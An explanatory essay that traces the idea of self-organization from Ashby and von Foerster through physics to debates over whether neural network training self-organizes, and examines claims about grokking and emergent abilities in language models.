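# Self-organization and the training of AI systems

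## What Ashby, von Foerster and others meant by self-organization

Self-organization is the rise of order in a system through the interactions of its parts, without a plan or controller. Flocks of birds and ant colonies are common examples. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby brought the term into scientific use in 1947 as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Physicists and economists later adopted it, and some AI safety researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, now apply it to the training of neural networks. Whether it fits depends on its definition, which its early users disagreed about, and Ashby came to argue that, strictly speaking, no machine organizes itself.

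A neural network turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train the network, developers choose an objective, or loss, which measures its error. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

The smallest case is a network with one weight, w, which turns an input x into the output w·x. Suppose the training input is 1, the right answer is 2, and the loss is the squared error, (w − 2)². The slope of this loss is 2(w − 2), and each training step subtracts 0.25 times the slope from the weight. Starting from w = 0, the slope is −4, so w rises to 1. There the slope is −2, so w rises to 1.5, and the next step takes it to 1.75. Each step halves the remaining distance to 2. After three steps, the network's rule for turning inputs into outputs has changed from "multiply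 by 0" to "multiply by 1.75", while the rule for updating the weight has stayed the same.

### A machine that changes its own settings

In 1947, Ashby asked whether a machine could be strictly determinate, so that its present state always fixes its next one, and still reorganize itself. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), a review of the field, credits Ashby with coining "self-organizing system" to show that it could. Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* mentions a few older passing uses of the term and treats the 1947 paper as the first sustained use. *Self-Organizing System*, an online reference entry from Principia Cybernetica Web, cites a 1962 preface that instead credits the term to two engineers, Farley and Clark, in 1954, seven years after Ashby's paper.

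The question grew out of a dispute over whether living organisms are determinate or can change spontaneously. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, argued that both sides could be right. His argument relies on what he called step-functions, which are variables that hold one value until the system reaches a critical state and then jump to another. Suppose a machine has three variables, A, B and S, where S is a step-function with two possible values. An observer who records all three finds a single fixed rule. If the observer records only A and B, they follow one pattern on some occasions and a different pattern on others, and nothing in A or B explains the switch. The change looks spontaneous because it is caused by S, which the observer did not record.

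Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test the idea. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and Ashby called the angles of the four magnets the machine's main variables. Jeffrey Goldstein, in his introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), calls them essential variables, because the machine works only while they stay within a certain range.

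Each unit produced a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre and sent that current to the other three units. In each receiving unit, the current passed through one control that set its direction and another that set its strength, then through a coil that pushed the unit's magnet. Every magnet therefore moved all the others. With some settings of the controls, all four magnets came to rest at the centre and returned there after a push, but with others they swung away from it faster and faster.

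Ashby then used four rotary switches, one for each unit, to change the settings automatically. Each switch had 25 positions, giving 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the electrical values at those positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch stepped from position to position until the magnet came back. No part of the mechanism worked out which position would help. The switches moved on from settings that led to a runaway and stayed at the first setting that kept the magnets near the centre. Ashby called a system with this property ultrastable.

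In one recorded trial, a single homeostat unit fed its output back into itself, and the operator reversed the connection so that the magnet became unstable. The first new switch position happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, three positions failed before a fourth worked. Ashby compared this with an aircraft's automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round makes every roll worse. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until its switches reached a setting that levelled the plane.

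Training resembles the homeostat in that a background process changes the settings that govern the system's visible behaviour. But gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to work out which way to move each weight, while the homeostat only tried settings and dropped those that failed. In both cases a person decided what counts as success, since Ashby fixed the 45-degree limit and developers choose the loss.

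### Why Ashby denied that any machine organizes itself

By 1962 Ashby had used the analysis to argue against the term itself. He defined a system's organization as the rule that takes its present state to its next state. A self-organizing system would therefore have to change its own rule. Shalizi explains in his notebook entry why this cannot happen. If the rule depends on the state, so that the system does one thing when hot and another when cold, the two instructions together form one larger rule that never changes. If an outside input changes the rule, the change is not the system's own, and enlarging the system to include the source of the input only produces a bigger system with one fixed rule.

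*More on self-organisation varieties*, a commentary, quotes Ashby's conclusion that "no machine can be self-organizing in this sense." He did allow that a machine can appear self-organizing when it is coupled to another machine and changes as part of the combined whole. The homeostat fits that description. Goldstein explains in the introduction to Ashby's paper that the homeostat's new behaviour came from a higher level that reset the lower level at random, and that Ashby saw no need to suppose an inborn tendency to change.

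The one-weight example can extend this argument to neural networks, though the extension is not Ashby's. If the system is the network alone, its rule changes from "multiply by 0" to "multiply by 1.75", but gradient descent makes the change from outside. If the system also includes the training procedure, it follows the same rule at every step, which halves the present weight and adds 1, taking the weight from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 1.75. Neither system changes its own organization in Ashby's strict sense.

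Ashby's argument is sound, but it depends heavily on his strict definition of self-organization, and Shalizi doubts that most people have that definition in mind. If self-organization means the rise of order, a system can self-organize under fixed rules. Birds, for example, can follow the same rules before and after they form a flock, while their arrangement changes.

Ashby also offered a weaker sense of self-organization. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes him arguing that any determinate system heading for equilibrium goes from many states to a few, and in doing so performs a selection. Gradient descent fits this sense, since the weight in the example approaches 2 wherever it starts. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl fits too, so this sense does little to distinguish neural networks from other systems. Shalizi points out that Ashby's claim is also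 too broad, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle.

### Measuring order

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, made a similar denial on thermodynamic grounds. He stated his thesis in an address in Chicago on 5 May 1959, now the opening chapter of his *Understanding Understanding* (2003): "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy, roughly the disorder, of an isolated system cannot fall. If a self-organizing system and its surroundings together form an isolated universe, the surroundings must become more disordered when the system becomes more ordered, and any irreversible process increases the disorder of the whole. If the system alone is isolated, the law applies to it directly, so its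 own entropy cannot fall.

Von Foerster kept the term anyway, on the condition that it refers to a system in constant contact with an environment from which it can draw energy and order. The next problem was how to measure order. He borrowed a quantity called redundancy from Claude Shannon's theory of information:

R = 1 − H/Hm

Here H is the system's entropy in Shannon's sense, meaning the uncertainty about which state the system is in, and Hm is the largest value H could take. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. R is 0 when disorder is at its maximum and 1 when nothing is uncertain. A system organizes itself when R rises over time. Differentiating the formula gives the condition

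H·dHm/dt > Hm·dH/dt

where dH/dt and dHm/dt are the rates at which the two entropies change.

A fall in uncertainty can therefore increase order. A system with four equally likely states has H = Hm = 2 bits, so R is 0. If one state becomes far more likely than the others and H drops to 0.5 bits, R rises to 0.75.

R can also grow because the possible disorder, Hm, increases while the actual disorder, H, does not. Two components with two states each have an Hm of 2 bits, so if H is 1 bit, R is 0.5. Adding two more such components raises Hm to 4 bits, and if H stays at 1 bit, R rises to 0.75. Keeping H constant is demanding because the new components must add no uncertainty, for example by always copying the old ones. Adding sand to a bucket does not meet this condition unless someone places every grain in line with those already there. R can also rise when both quantities change. For example,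 if H rises from 1 to 1.5 bits while Hm rises from 2 to 4, R rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

Ashby counted only a fall in H as self-organization. In a 1961 handout that Principia Cybernetica Web quotes, he objected to counting growth in Hm because Hm can rise only if someone redefines the system by changing its number of states.

Training passes even Ashby's version of the test, at least in the one-weight case. If many copies of the network start with different weights and all are trained, a copy that starts at 0 reaches 1.75 after three steps, and one that starts at 4 reaches 2.25. As the copies' weights converge on 2, uncertainty about the weight falls and R rises. Von Foerster's condition about the environment then matters most, because the order the weight gains is the number 2, which was in the training data from the start.

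### Designed parts and an undesigned arrangement

Von Foerster thought that a system could draw on disorder in its surroundings as well as order. He named this principle "order from noise" and illustrated it by asking his audience to imagine small, light cubes with a magnetized square glued to each face. The cubes go into a box with tiny glass pebbles that let them slide, and someone shakes the box. If every face of every cube has its north pole outward, the cubes repel one another and spread out. If half of them have one face reversed, the cubes pair up. In a third case, the three faces that meet at one corner of each cube have one polarity and the other three have the opposite polarity. Von Foerster expected these cubes to assemble themselves into an intricate structure.

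The shaking is the same each time and carries no information about the result. It keeps moving the cubes into new positions, and the magnets hold some of them in place. Von Foerster joked that if the audience had not known about the magnets, he would have credited the result to the shaking and some little demons in the box. But he had chosen the magnets, which made the final structure likely even though nobody laid it out. The example counts as self-organization only if the properties of the cubes are taken as given. Developers are in a comparable position when they choose a network's design and its loss but not the values of its weights.

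Von Foerster also warned that a system without a skin has no obvious boundary, so whoever studies it has to decide what is inside. His later second-order cybernetics treats the observer as part of what is being studied. In this view, the observer chooses the boundary, so it is not a fact about the system alone.

Whether a system counts as self-organizing also depends on the observer's level of description. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen give the example of a system with four states, which an observer can also group into two pairs. A change in the probabilities of the four states raises their entropy from about 1.72 to 1.97 bits but lowers the entropy of the pairs from 1 to about 0.97 bits, so the system becomes less ordered in one description and more ordered in the other. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organization is a way of modelling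 systems and that almost any changing system can qualify under a suitable description. If so, calling training self-organization conveys very little unless the speaker also specifies the boundary, the level of description and the measure of order.

### The conferences of 1959 to 1962

Researchers in cybernetics and artificial intelligence still discussed these questions together. According to Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, the 1959 conference brought together cyberneticians such as Warren McCulloch and Gordon Pask, the artificial intelligence founders Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, and the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt. Von Foerster's laboratory organized a second meeting in June 1960 at Allerton Park in Illinois, where the economist Friedrich Hayek was among the participants. The US Office of Naval Research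 sponsored it, and Ashby's 1962 paper appeared in its proceedings, von Foerster and Zopf's *Principles of self-organization* (1962). In *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms*, the historian Evelyn Fox Keller (2009) traces the cybernetic view of self-organization largely to its promotion by von Foerster and Marshall Yovits, who directed the Office of Naval Research's information systems branch.

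Murray Babcock's Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton illustrates the kind of self-organization that members of von Foerster's laboratory hoped for. It was a network of artificial neurons whose connections grew stronger with use. When activity fell too low, a component fed in random signals. Babcock specified how each unit behaved but not what the whole network would do. Asaro explains that a machine designed to reach a predetermined order would have been "other-organized" instead of "self-organized".

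Each of Babcock's connections changed according to the signals passing through it, which researchers now call a local rule. Gradient descent instead adjusts every weight using an error measured at the network's output. By the laboratory's standard, so, training looks partly other-organized, because developers specify the result they want but not the internal arrangement that produces it.

### Dissipative structures and order parameters

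The term "self-organization" changed its meaning again when physicists adopted it. Keller writes that they distinguished organisms from machines, because a machine depends on an outside designer, and grouped organisms with patterns that arise spontaneously in inorganic matter, such as thunderstorms.

The chemist Ilya Prigogine studied patterns, which he called dissipative structures, that persist far from equilibrium because energy or matter keeps flowing through the system. The system sheds the entropy it generates as heat. For instance, a thin layer of liquid circulates in regular rolls when it is hot enough at the bottom. The natural counterpart in training is a network whose weights take on structure under a steady flow of data and updates. The comparison fails when the flow stops, because the rolls soon disappear, while trained weights remain unchanged and can be stored for years.

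Hermann Haken, a German physicist, used the laser as his main example. At low power its atoms emit light independently, and above a threshold they emit in step. Haken described the change with an order parameter, a slowly varying quantity that many parts jointly produce and that in turn governs each of them. In a laser, the order parameter is the strength of the shared light wave. The loss in AI training is a poor counterpart because developers define it before training begins, although it is also a single number that affects every weight. A better candidate comes from physicists' models of learning, in which a small network learns to imitate a reference network. The overlap between the two networks' weights can summarize thousands of individual values and help predict how learning will proceed. Even there, the reference network supplies the right answers from outside, while a laser's atoms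 have no pattern to copy. Researchers can't calculate such an overlap for a large language model because it has no known reference network.

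## Does a neural network organize itself during training?

Researchers who call training self-organization point out that nobody designed the order inside a trained network, while their critics emphasize the fact that someone chose the network's objective.

Hendrycks's 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* groups neural networks with ant colonies, economies and brains as complex systems, whose behaviour nobody can work out by studying the parts one at a time. It lists seven hallmarks of such systems and gives examples from neural networks.

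| Hallmark | Meaning | Example in neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The whole has features that no part has | Large language models do three-digit arithmetic without specific training in it |
| Feedback and nonlinearity | Effects loop back on their causes, and small changes can have large effects | A little added noise makes a network confidently mislabel a picture of a cat |
| Self-organization | The parts arrange themselves without central control | No plan assigns functions to parts of the network |
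| Self-organized criticality | The system keeps itself near a tipping point | Accuracy jumps suddenly during training |
| Distributed functionality | The parts share tasks loosely | One feature of an image activates many neurons |
| Scalable structure | Properties change disproportionately with size | The loss follows a power law in network size and amount of data |
| Adaptive behaviour | The system adjusts to new demands | A language model picks up a task from a few examples |

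Most of these hallmarks have little bearing on whether training is self-organization. A light switch is nonlinear, for instance, but it did not organize itself. The argument depends on the third hallmark. Hendrycks writes that a network "largely self-organizes during training", because it starts in disorder and interactions among its parts determine its final shape. Hendrycks concedes some top-down control, since training adjusts every weight to reduce the loss, using slopes calculated by backpropagation. But the summary of the passage omits this concession and describes networks as arranging themselves "without any external or central control". That is wrong for ordinary training, because both the loss and the update rule come from outside the network.

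There is some direct evidence that order forms across many neurons at once. In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) trained three-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits and measured how closely the activity of different neurons rose and fell together. Correlations appeared within about 10 training steps and linked a large share of the neurons by about step 100. By the end of training, after about 200,000 steps, the correlated group was smaller and more compact. This growth and later shrinkage was weaker in larger networks. Liu and Wang call trained networks adaptive, self-organizing systems. Their measurements support the idea that the order is collective, but don't show how much of it comes from the loss and the data.

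Jacob Steinhardt, in whose laboratory Hendrycks was a doctoral student, made a similar comparison in 2023. He classed deep networks as complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts that adapt to their environment and to one another. One objection is that people, animals and firms adapt by themselves, while an artificial neuron only does arithmetic. The workshop report *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021) makes some agency or responsiveness in the parts a condition of collective intelligence.

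Steinhardt replied that groups of neurons could come to act as agents, much as a compulsion in a human brain can sustain itself and resist treatment. This is a conjecture, and he identified no such group in an artificial network. He added that a deployed network interacts with people and firms, which do adapt. That is true, but it concerns a larger system that includes the users, not whether the network organizes itself during training. In any case, self-organization does not require agents. Von Foerster expected his magnetic cubes to assemble even though they had no agency.

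### What developers fix and what they leave open

Developers choose the loss, the update rule and the training data. Shalizi's notebook entry *Self-Organization* (1997) reserves the term for things that become more organized "without being shaped from the outside". *Self-Organizing Systems* (Gershenson, 2024) similarly requires control to come from within the system, not from an outside controller that explicitly directs the parts. Backpropagation comes close to being such a controller because it computes a separate change for each weight at each step.

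*The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) uses local rules, like those in Babcock's automaton, as the criterion for self-organization. It classes ant colonies and drone swarms as self-organizing, and supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers, as engineering optimization. It puts language models in a third group, whose abilities depend on scale and which are "not self-organized by local rules". That description is accurate, but the separate group is hard to justify because language models also learn by gradient descent from known answers, which are the next words in their training texts.

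A training objective can leave individual weights undetermined, even in a network with only two weights in a row. Suppose the output is w₁·w₂·x, the input is 1, the correct answer is 2 and the loss is (w₁w₂ − 2)². The slope for w₁ is 2(w₁w₂ − 2)·w₂, so the change in w₁ depends on w₂, and likewise for w₂. If both weights start at 1 and the training steps are small, both end near 1.41. If w₁ starts at 2 and w₂ at 0, they end near 2.20 and 0.91. The product is 2 in both cases, as the developers wanted, but the individual weights depend on their starting values and on how they affected each other during training.

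Large networks have billions of weights and vastly more ways to set them that reach the same loss. People choose the training target but do not plan how the weights are arranged to meet it. One name for this is guided self-organization, which *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) describes as steering a system's own dynamics towards a desired configuration. The term fits training loosely, because a flock moves whether or not anyone steers it, but under plain gradient descent the weights do not move at all without an error signal.

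Gershenson and Heylighen argue that calling most artificial systems self-organizing is unnecessary, because people can easily understand the rules those systems follow. Neural networks are different, since the update rule is simple but the workings of the trained weights are not. However, Gershenson and Heylighen also advise designers of self-organizing systems not to build in the purpose explicitly, and choosing a loss does that. In 2024, Gershenson wrote that it remained to be seen whether calling large language models self-organizing would bring any benefit.

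Engineers who want to build self-organizing AI often contrast it with today's networks. Ha and Tang (2021), in *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning*, compare deep learning to building a bridge that stays the same in any weather, whereas army ants build bridges from their own bodies and adjust them as conditions change. Sebastian Risi's essay *The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling* likewise describes current systems as brittle and rigid. *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (2019) objects to programming the architecture by hand and proposes networks that grow their own.

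Yet Ha and Tang also see self-organizing behaviour in neural networks, especially those that repeat one small module many times. In one example, each module receives a single pixel of a handwritten digit and exchanges messages with its neighbours until most modules output the same digit. Gradient descent trained the modules to do this. A network can therefore self-organize when it runs, even if its training was ordinary optimization.

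### Learning from local information

Some learning rules need no error signal from the output. The best-known example is the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen's network, which researchers also call a self-organizing map, as *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* notes. Its units sit on a grid, and each unit i has a list of weights, w_i. When an input x arrives, the unit whose weights are closest to x wins, and the winner and its neighbours on the grid move towards the input:

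w_i ← w_i + η·h·(x − w_i)

Here η is the step size, and h is 1 for the winner and smaller for units further away. Suppose the input is 0.6 and η is 0.5. A winner at 0.4 moves to 0.5, and a neighbour at 0.2 with h = 0.5 moves to 0.3. After many inputs, units that are close together on the grid usually respond to similar inputs, although nobody assigned any unit its place. The rule is not perfectly local, because finding the winner requires comparing all the units.

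In general, the map does not move down the slope of any single function, so it has no counterpart to the loss. If it did, moving unit 2 would change the pull on unit 1 at the same rate as moving unit 1 changes the pull on unit 2. Take three units in a row at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let h be 1 for the winner, 1/2 for its immediate neighbours and 0 beyond them. Moving unit 2 changes the average pull on unit 1 at a rate of 1/6, but moving unit 1 changes the average pull on unit 2 at a rate of only 1/24. The rates differ because a small move changes which unit wins some of the inputs, and this affects the pull on neighbouring units unequally. For a finite list of inputs, a suitable function exists, but it jumps whenever an input changes winner.

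It would be a mistake to conclude that local rules never optimize anything. In Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Erkki Oja, another Finnish researcher, added a term that stops the weights from growing without limit:

w ← w + η·y·(x − y·w)

Under Oja's rule, each connection adjusts its weight w using only that weight, its own input x and the neuron's output y. If the inputs average zero, the weights settle in the direction along which the inputs vary most, which gives the output the greatest variance possible for weights of the same overall length. The rule is local and also maximizes this variance, so a learning process can be both self-organization and optimization.

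### Tuning a network to its critical point

Signals can fade or grow as they pass through a deep network. If each of ten layers weakened a signal by a fifth, about a tenth of it would be left at the end. If each layer strengthened it by a quarter, it would grow more than ninefold. The signal keeps its strength at a critical point between these two regimes. Researchers call such a point the edge of chaos when small differences between inputs fade on one side of it and grow on the other.

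A system shows self-organized criticality when its own dynamics bring it to a critical point without anyone tuning it. In the standard example, falling grains steepen a sandpile until it reaches a critical slope, after which a single grain can set off an avalanche of any size.

Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, tested whether a local rule could bring a deep network to its critical point. Their networks had nine hidden layers, the layers between input and output, with 1,600 neurons in each. Vock and Meisel fed in handwritten digits in batches of 32 and measured how much each neuron's output varied from image to image. If the variation was below a threshold, the rule strengthened a few of the neuron's incoming connections, chosen at random, by 0.001 each, and if it was above, the rule weakened them by the same amount. At each step, half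 of the neurons had 1% of their incoming connections changed. The rule used neither the digits' labels nor any measurement of the whole network.

Some networks started with weights so small that signals vanished within a few layers, and others with weights up to eight times as large, so that signals grew. After 20 passes through the images, all had converged on the same state, in which activity at the output matched activity at the input and small differences between inputs neither grew nor shrank. But the experimenters did set one number, the threshold, to the average variation in the images, much as Ashby set the 45-degree limit for the homeostat.

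Vock and Meisel then trained networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer to classify the digits, following each gradient descent update with a local one. Gradient descent alone pushed the networks past the critical point, into the regime where differences grow. Stronger local updates kept the networks closer to the critical point but lowered their accuracy, which was highest with gradient descent alone. The two kinds of update pointed partly in opposite directions.

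Ordinary training took these networks away from criticality, which is a problem for Hendrycks's fourth hallmark. Vock and Meisel's earlier work suggests that successful modern networks tend to operate near a critical point, and that keeping a network there can improve learning. But in that work they added criticality to the loss, so they tuned the network themselves.

### A learning circuit that assembles itself

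The two-weight network also shows why gradient descent is hard to carry out locally. The slope for w₁ contains w₂, so the error has to reach w₁ through an exact copy of w₂. A computer can look up the value, but a brain would need separate connections to carry the error backwards, and it isn't clear what would keep their strengths equal to those of the forward connections.

*How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2026) proposes treating self-organization as a matter of degree. At the lowest level, only the weights organize themselves. At the next level, the circuit that adjusts the weights also assembles itself, and at the level above that, so does the scaffold that holds the circuit. The paper puts backpropagation at the lowest level because people design everything except the weights.

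Their own circuit has two streams of neurons, one carrying the input forward and the other the error back. Cross-connections between the streams deliver teaching signals without making neurons fire. All the connections start random, and each changes by the product of two signals available where it meets a neuron, minus a small decay. If two sets of cross-connections link the same groups of neurons in opposite directions and learn at the same rate, they receive the same addition at every step, so the difference between them only decays. With a decay of 1% per step, about 37% of the initial mismatch would remain after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

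Liao and colleagues prove this result for any starting values. They also prove that the circuit's updates approximate a form of gradient descent with learned step sizes if the forward and backward pathways as a whole stay closely matched. This second kind of matching usually improved in successful runs, but they don't prove that it must. In one example with four hidden layers, the matching broke down and training failed.

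The circuit classified images more accurately than backpropagation on six of seven datasets. Its largest lead was on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where it scored 51.91% against 50.36%. Its other leads were half a percentage point or less, and on chest X-rays it scored slightly lower, at 73.21% against 73.26%. Liao and colleagues had picked the best of 64 combinations of learning rates for the circuit. Modern image classifiers score well above 90% on CIFAR-10, so these results show that the circuit can match backpropagation in small, simple networks but leave open how well it would perform in large ones.

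*The Self-Assembling Brain* (Huh, 2026), a commentary in the same journal, points out that small errors in the backward stream can compound as networks get deeper. The backward stream also ignores which forward neurons are silent, which could matter more in harder tasks. Huh adds that the supposedly uniform learning rule is really two, because connections within a stream learn from a third signal while those between streams learn from a direct correlation.

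The circuit also depends on two streams that Liao and colleagues specify in advance and on an error that comes from an objective they chose. In companion work, they replaced the streams with a randomly connected pool of neurons and let an evolutionary process add and remove connections, but they still fixed where the error entered. Their results show that self-organization can produce the mechanism of gradient descent, but they do not show a network arriving at its own objective.

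### Autopoiesis and the free energy principle

Two theories with roots in biology place the boundary elsewhere. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, in the 1970s to explain what makes something alive. An autopoietic system produces its own parts, as a cell does when its chemistry makes both the membrane around it and the molecules that keep the chemistry going. A neural network is not autopoietic, because training changes the values of its weights, but developers set the number of weights and factories make the chips that store them.

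Gershenson treats autopoiesis as a special case of self-organization, a reading that Maturana rejected. Autopoiesis is too strict a test for self-organization in general. It would exclude neural networks, but also standard examples such as flocks and lasers, because birds do not produce one another by flocking and a laser does not make its own atoms.

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle makes the category much wider. It holds that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were reducing its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of what it senses. Surprise is often too hard to calculate, so Friston uses a quantity that can never be lower:

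free energy = surprise + D

Here D, which is never negative, measures how far the system's implied beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from the best possible ones. On this view, self-organization is a kind of optimization, and the dispute over training largely disappears. For example, suppose the output of the one-weight network from earlier is the centre of a bell curve of possible answers with a variance of 1. The surprise of the right answer is then (w − 2)²/2 plus a constant, and every training step reduces this surprise.

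The main objection is that the free energy principle covers too much. If almost anything that lasts can count as reducing free energy, the principle cannot distinguish training from other processes. Finding a function that fits a system's behaviour also does not prove that the system works by minimizing it. Developers write the loss into the training procedure, whereas an observer infers a cell's free energy from its behaviour.

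## Does new structure appear suddenly and without warning?

Developers usually test ideas on small networks before paying to train large ones. This works if structure inside networks builds up steadily as they grow. If it appears abruptly, as order in a laser does when the power crosses a threshold, small networks are a poor guide to large ones, and the comparison between training and self-organization has practical consequences.

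The physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) is the classic argument that more of the same can produce something new. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. In a molecule of ammonia, the nitrogen atom flips from one side of the three hydrogen atoms to the other about 30 billion times a second, so over time it favours neither side. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip, and those that living things make all twist the same way. The underlying laws treat left and right alike in all three cases, but a chemist can't describe sugar without the idea of handedness.

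In this series, the flipping slows gradually as the molecules get heavier. Anderson wrote that matter undergoes mathematically sharp transitions only in the idealized limit of infinitely many particles. His main claim was that each level of complexity needs its own concepts, which can be true whether the new level appears suddenly or gradually.

In a 2022 series of blog posts, Steinhardt applied the argument to AI. His post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. It gives four examples. Cheap storage made learning from data practical in about 1995, and fast computers made deep networks practical in about 2015. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples, and in 2021 a small network showed grokking, a delayed jump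 to good performance on unseen examples. Steinhardt expected trends to break increasingly often because the gaps between these dates were shrinking.

Four examples picked in hindsight are weak evidence of acceleration, and Steinhardt conceded that selection and recency effects probably biased his list. In the series' *Appendix* he relied more on other sciences, where he found emergence so common that he thought it should be the default expectation for machine learning. That is a reason to expect new behaviour from larger systems, but not to expect it to appear suddenly.

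### Grokking is a change over time

In Steinhardt's last two examples, the GPT-3 family's translation scores rose from one model to a larger one, while the grokking network improved during a single training run without changing size.

In his textbook, Hendrycks confuses the amount of training with the size of the network. He uses grokking as an example of capabilities that "switch on" at a critical point as networks grow, but the network in the original experiment, described in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), had about 400,000 weights throughout. It was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it learned tables such as division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Half of the table was used for training and the other half for testing. The network fitted the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the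 test half, it showed very little improvement until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. Hendrycks reports these last two figures correctly, but both are numbers of training steps.

The jump also looks sharper than it was because the graph's time axis is logarithmic. The steep part of the curve, from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, covers nine times as many steps as the flat part before it.

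Even a sudden onset would not show self-organized criticality. Water in a freezer turns to ice abruptly, but only because the freezer cools it to its freezing point. The grokking experiments don't show a network bringing itself to a critical point as a sandpile does, and the timing depends heavily on people's choices. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%, and with plenty of data the delay mostly disappeared. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on tables like Power's. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics.

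### Do abilities jump with size?

The claim about size comes from Jason Wei and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ..." (quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, 2026), and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from small models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The last step is a thirteenfold increase in size, so these figures can't show how steeply accuracy rose in between.

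Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a mirage created by the choice of metric. They examined 29 metrics, according to *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an account from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Small models scored so low on some metrics that their real progress did not show, and the jumps disappeared under fairer metrics.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, and an answer counts only if every token is right. A ten-token answer then succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

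| Chance that each token is right | Ten-token answer fully right | Fifty-token answer fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

A steady rise in p therefore looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough, and longer answers make the change look more abrupt, as *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) also points out. The same calculation makes the improvement in the addition example look more gradual. If each answer had three digits and each digit were one token, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right.

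All-or-nothing scoring explains many jumps, but that does not make them harmless. An all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to users, since a computer program with one wrong token may not run at all. If scoring were the whole explanation, a continuous measure should remove the jump, but newer experiments show that it sometimes doesn't.

### The same network, trained many times

Most graphs of ability against size show one training run for each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting weights. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The two groups remained when they replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure,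 the loss on the worst token in each answer.

When training runs split into failures and successes, results can jump even if the chance of success rises gradually. Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful ones 90%, and a larger network raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. The average score rises from 27% to 54%, but the most common score goes from 0% to 90%, and a developer who trains one network of each size may well see that jump. In the addition experiment, the chance of success mostly rose gradually with size, but there was also a real threshold. No run succeeded until the networks had at least three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the components that determine how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions). Most runs still failed until the networks were larger than that.

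Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a language model with 500 million weights. They reset part of its final layers at random 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more, and above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. But guessing among four options would also score 25%, so learning to answer in the right format accounts for much of this jump.

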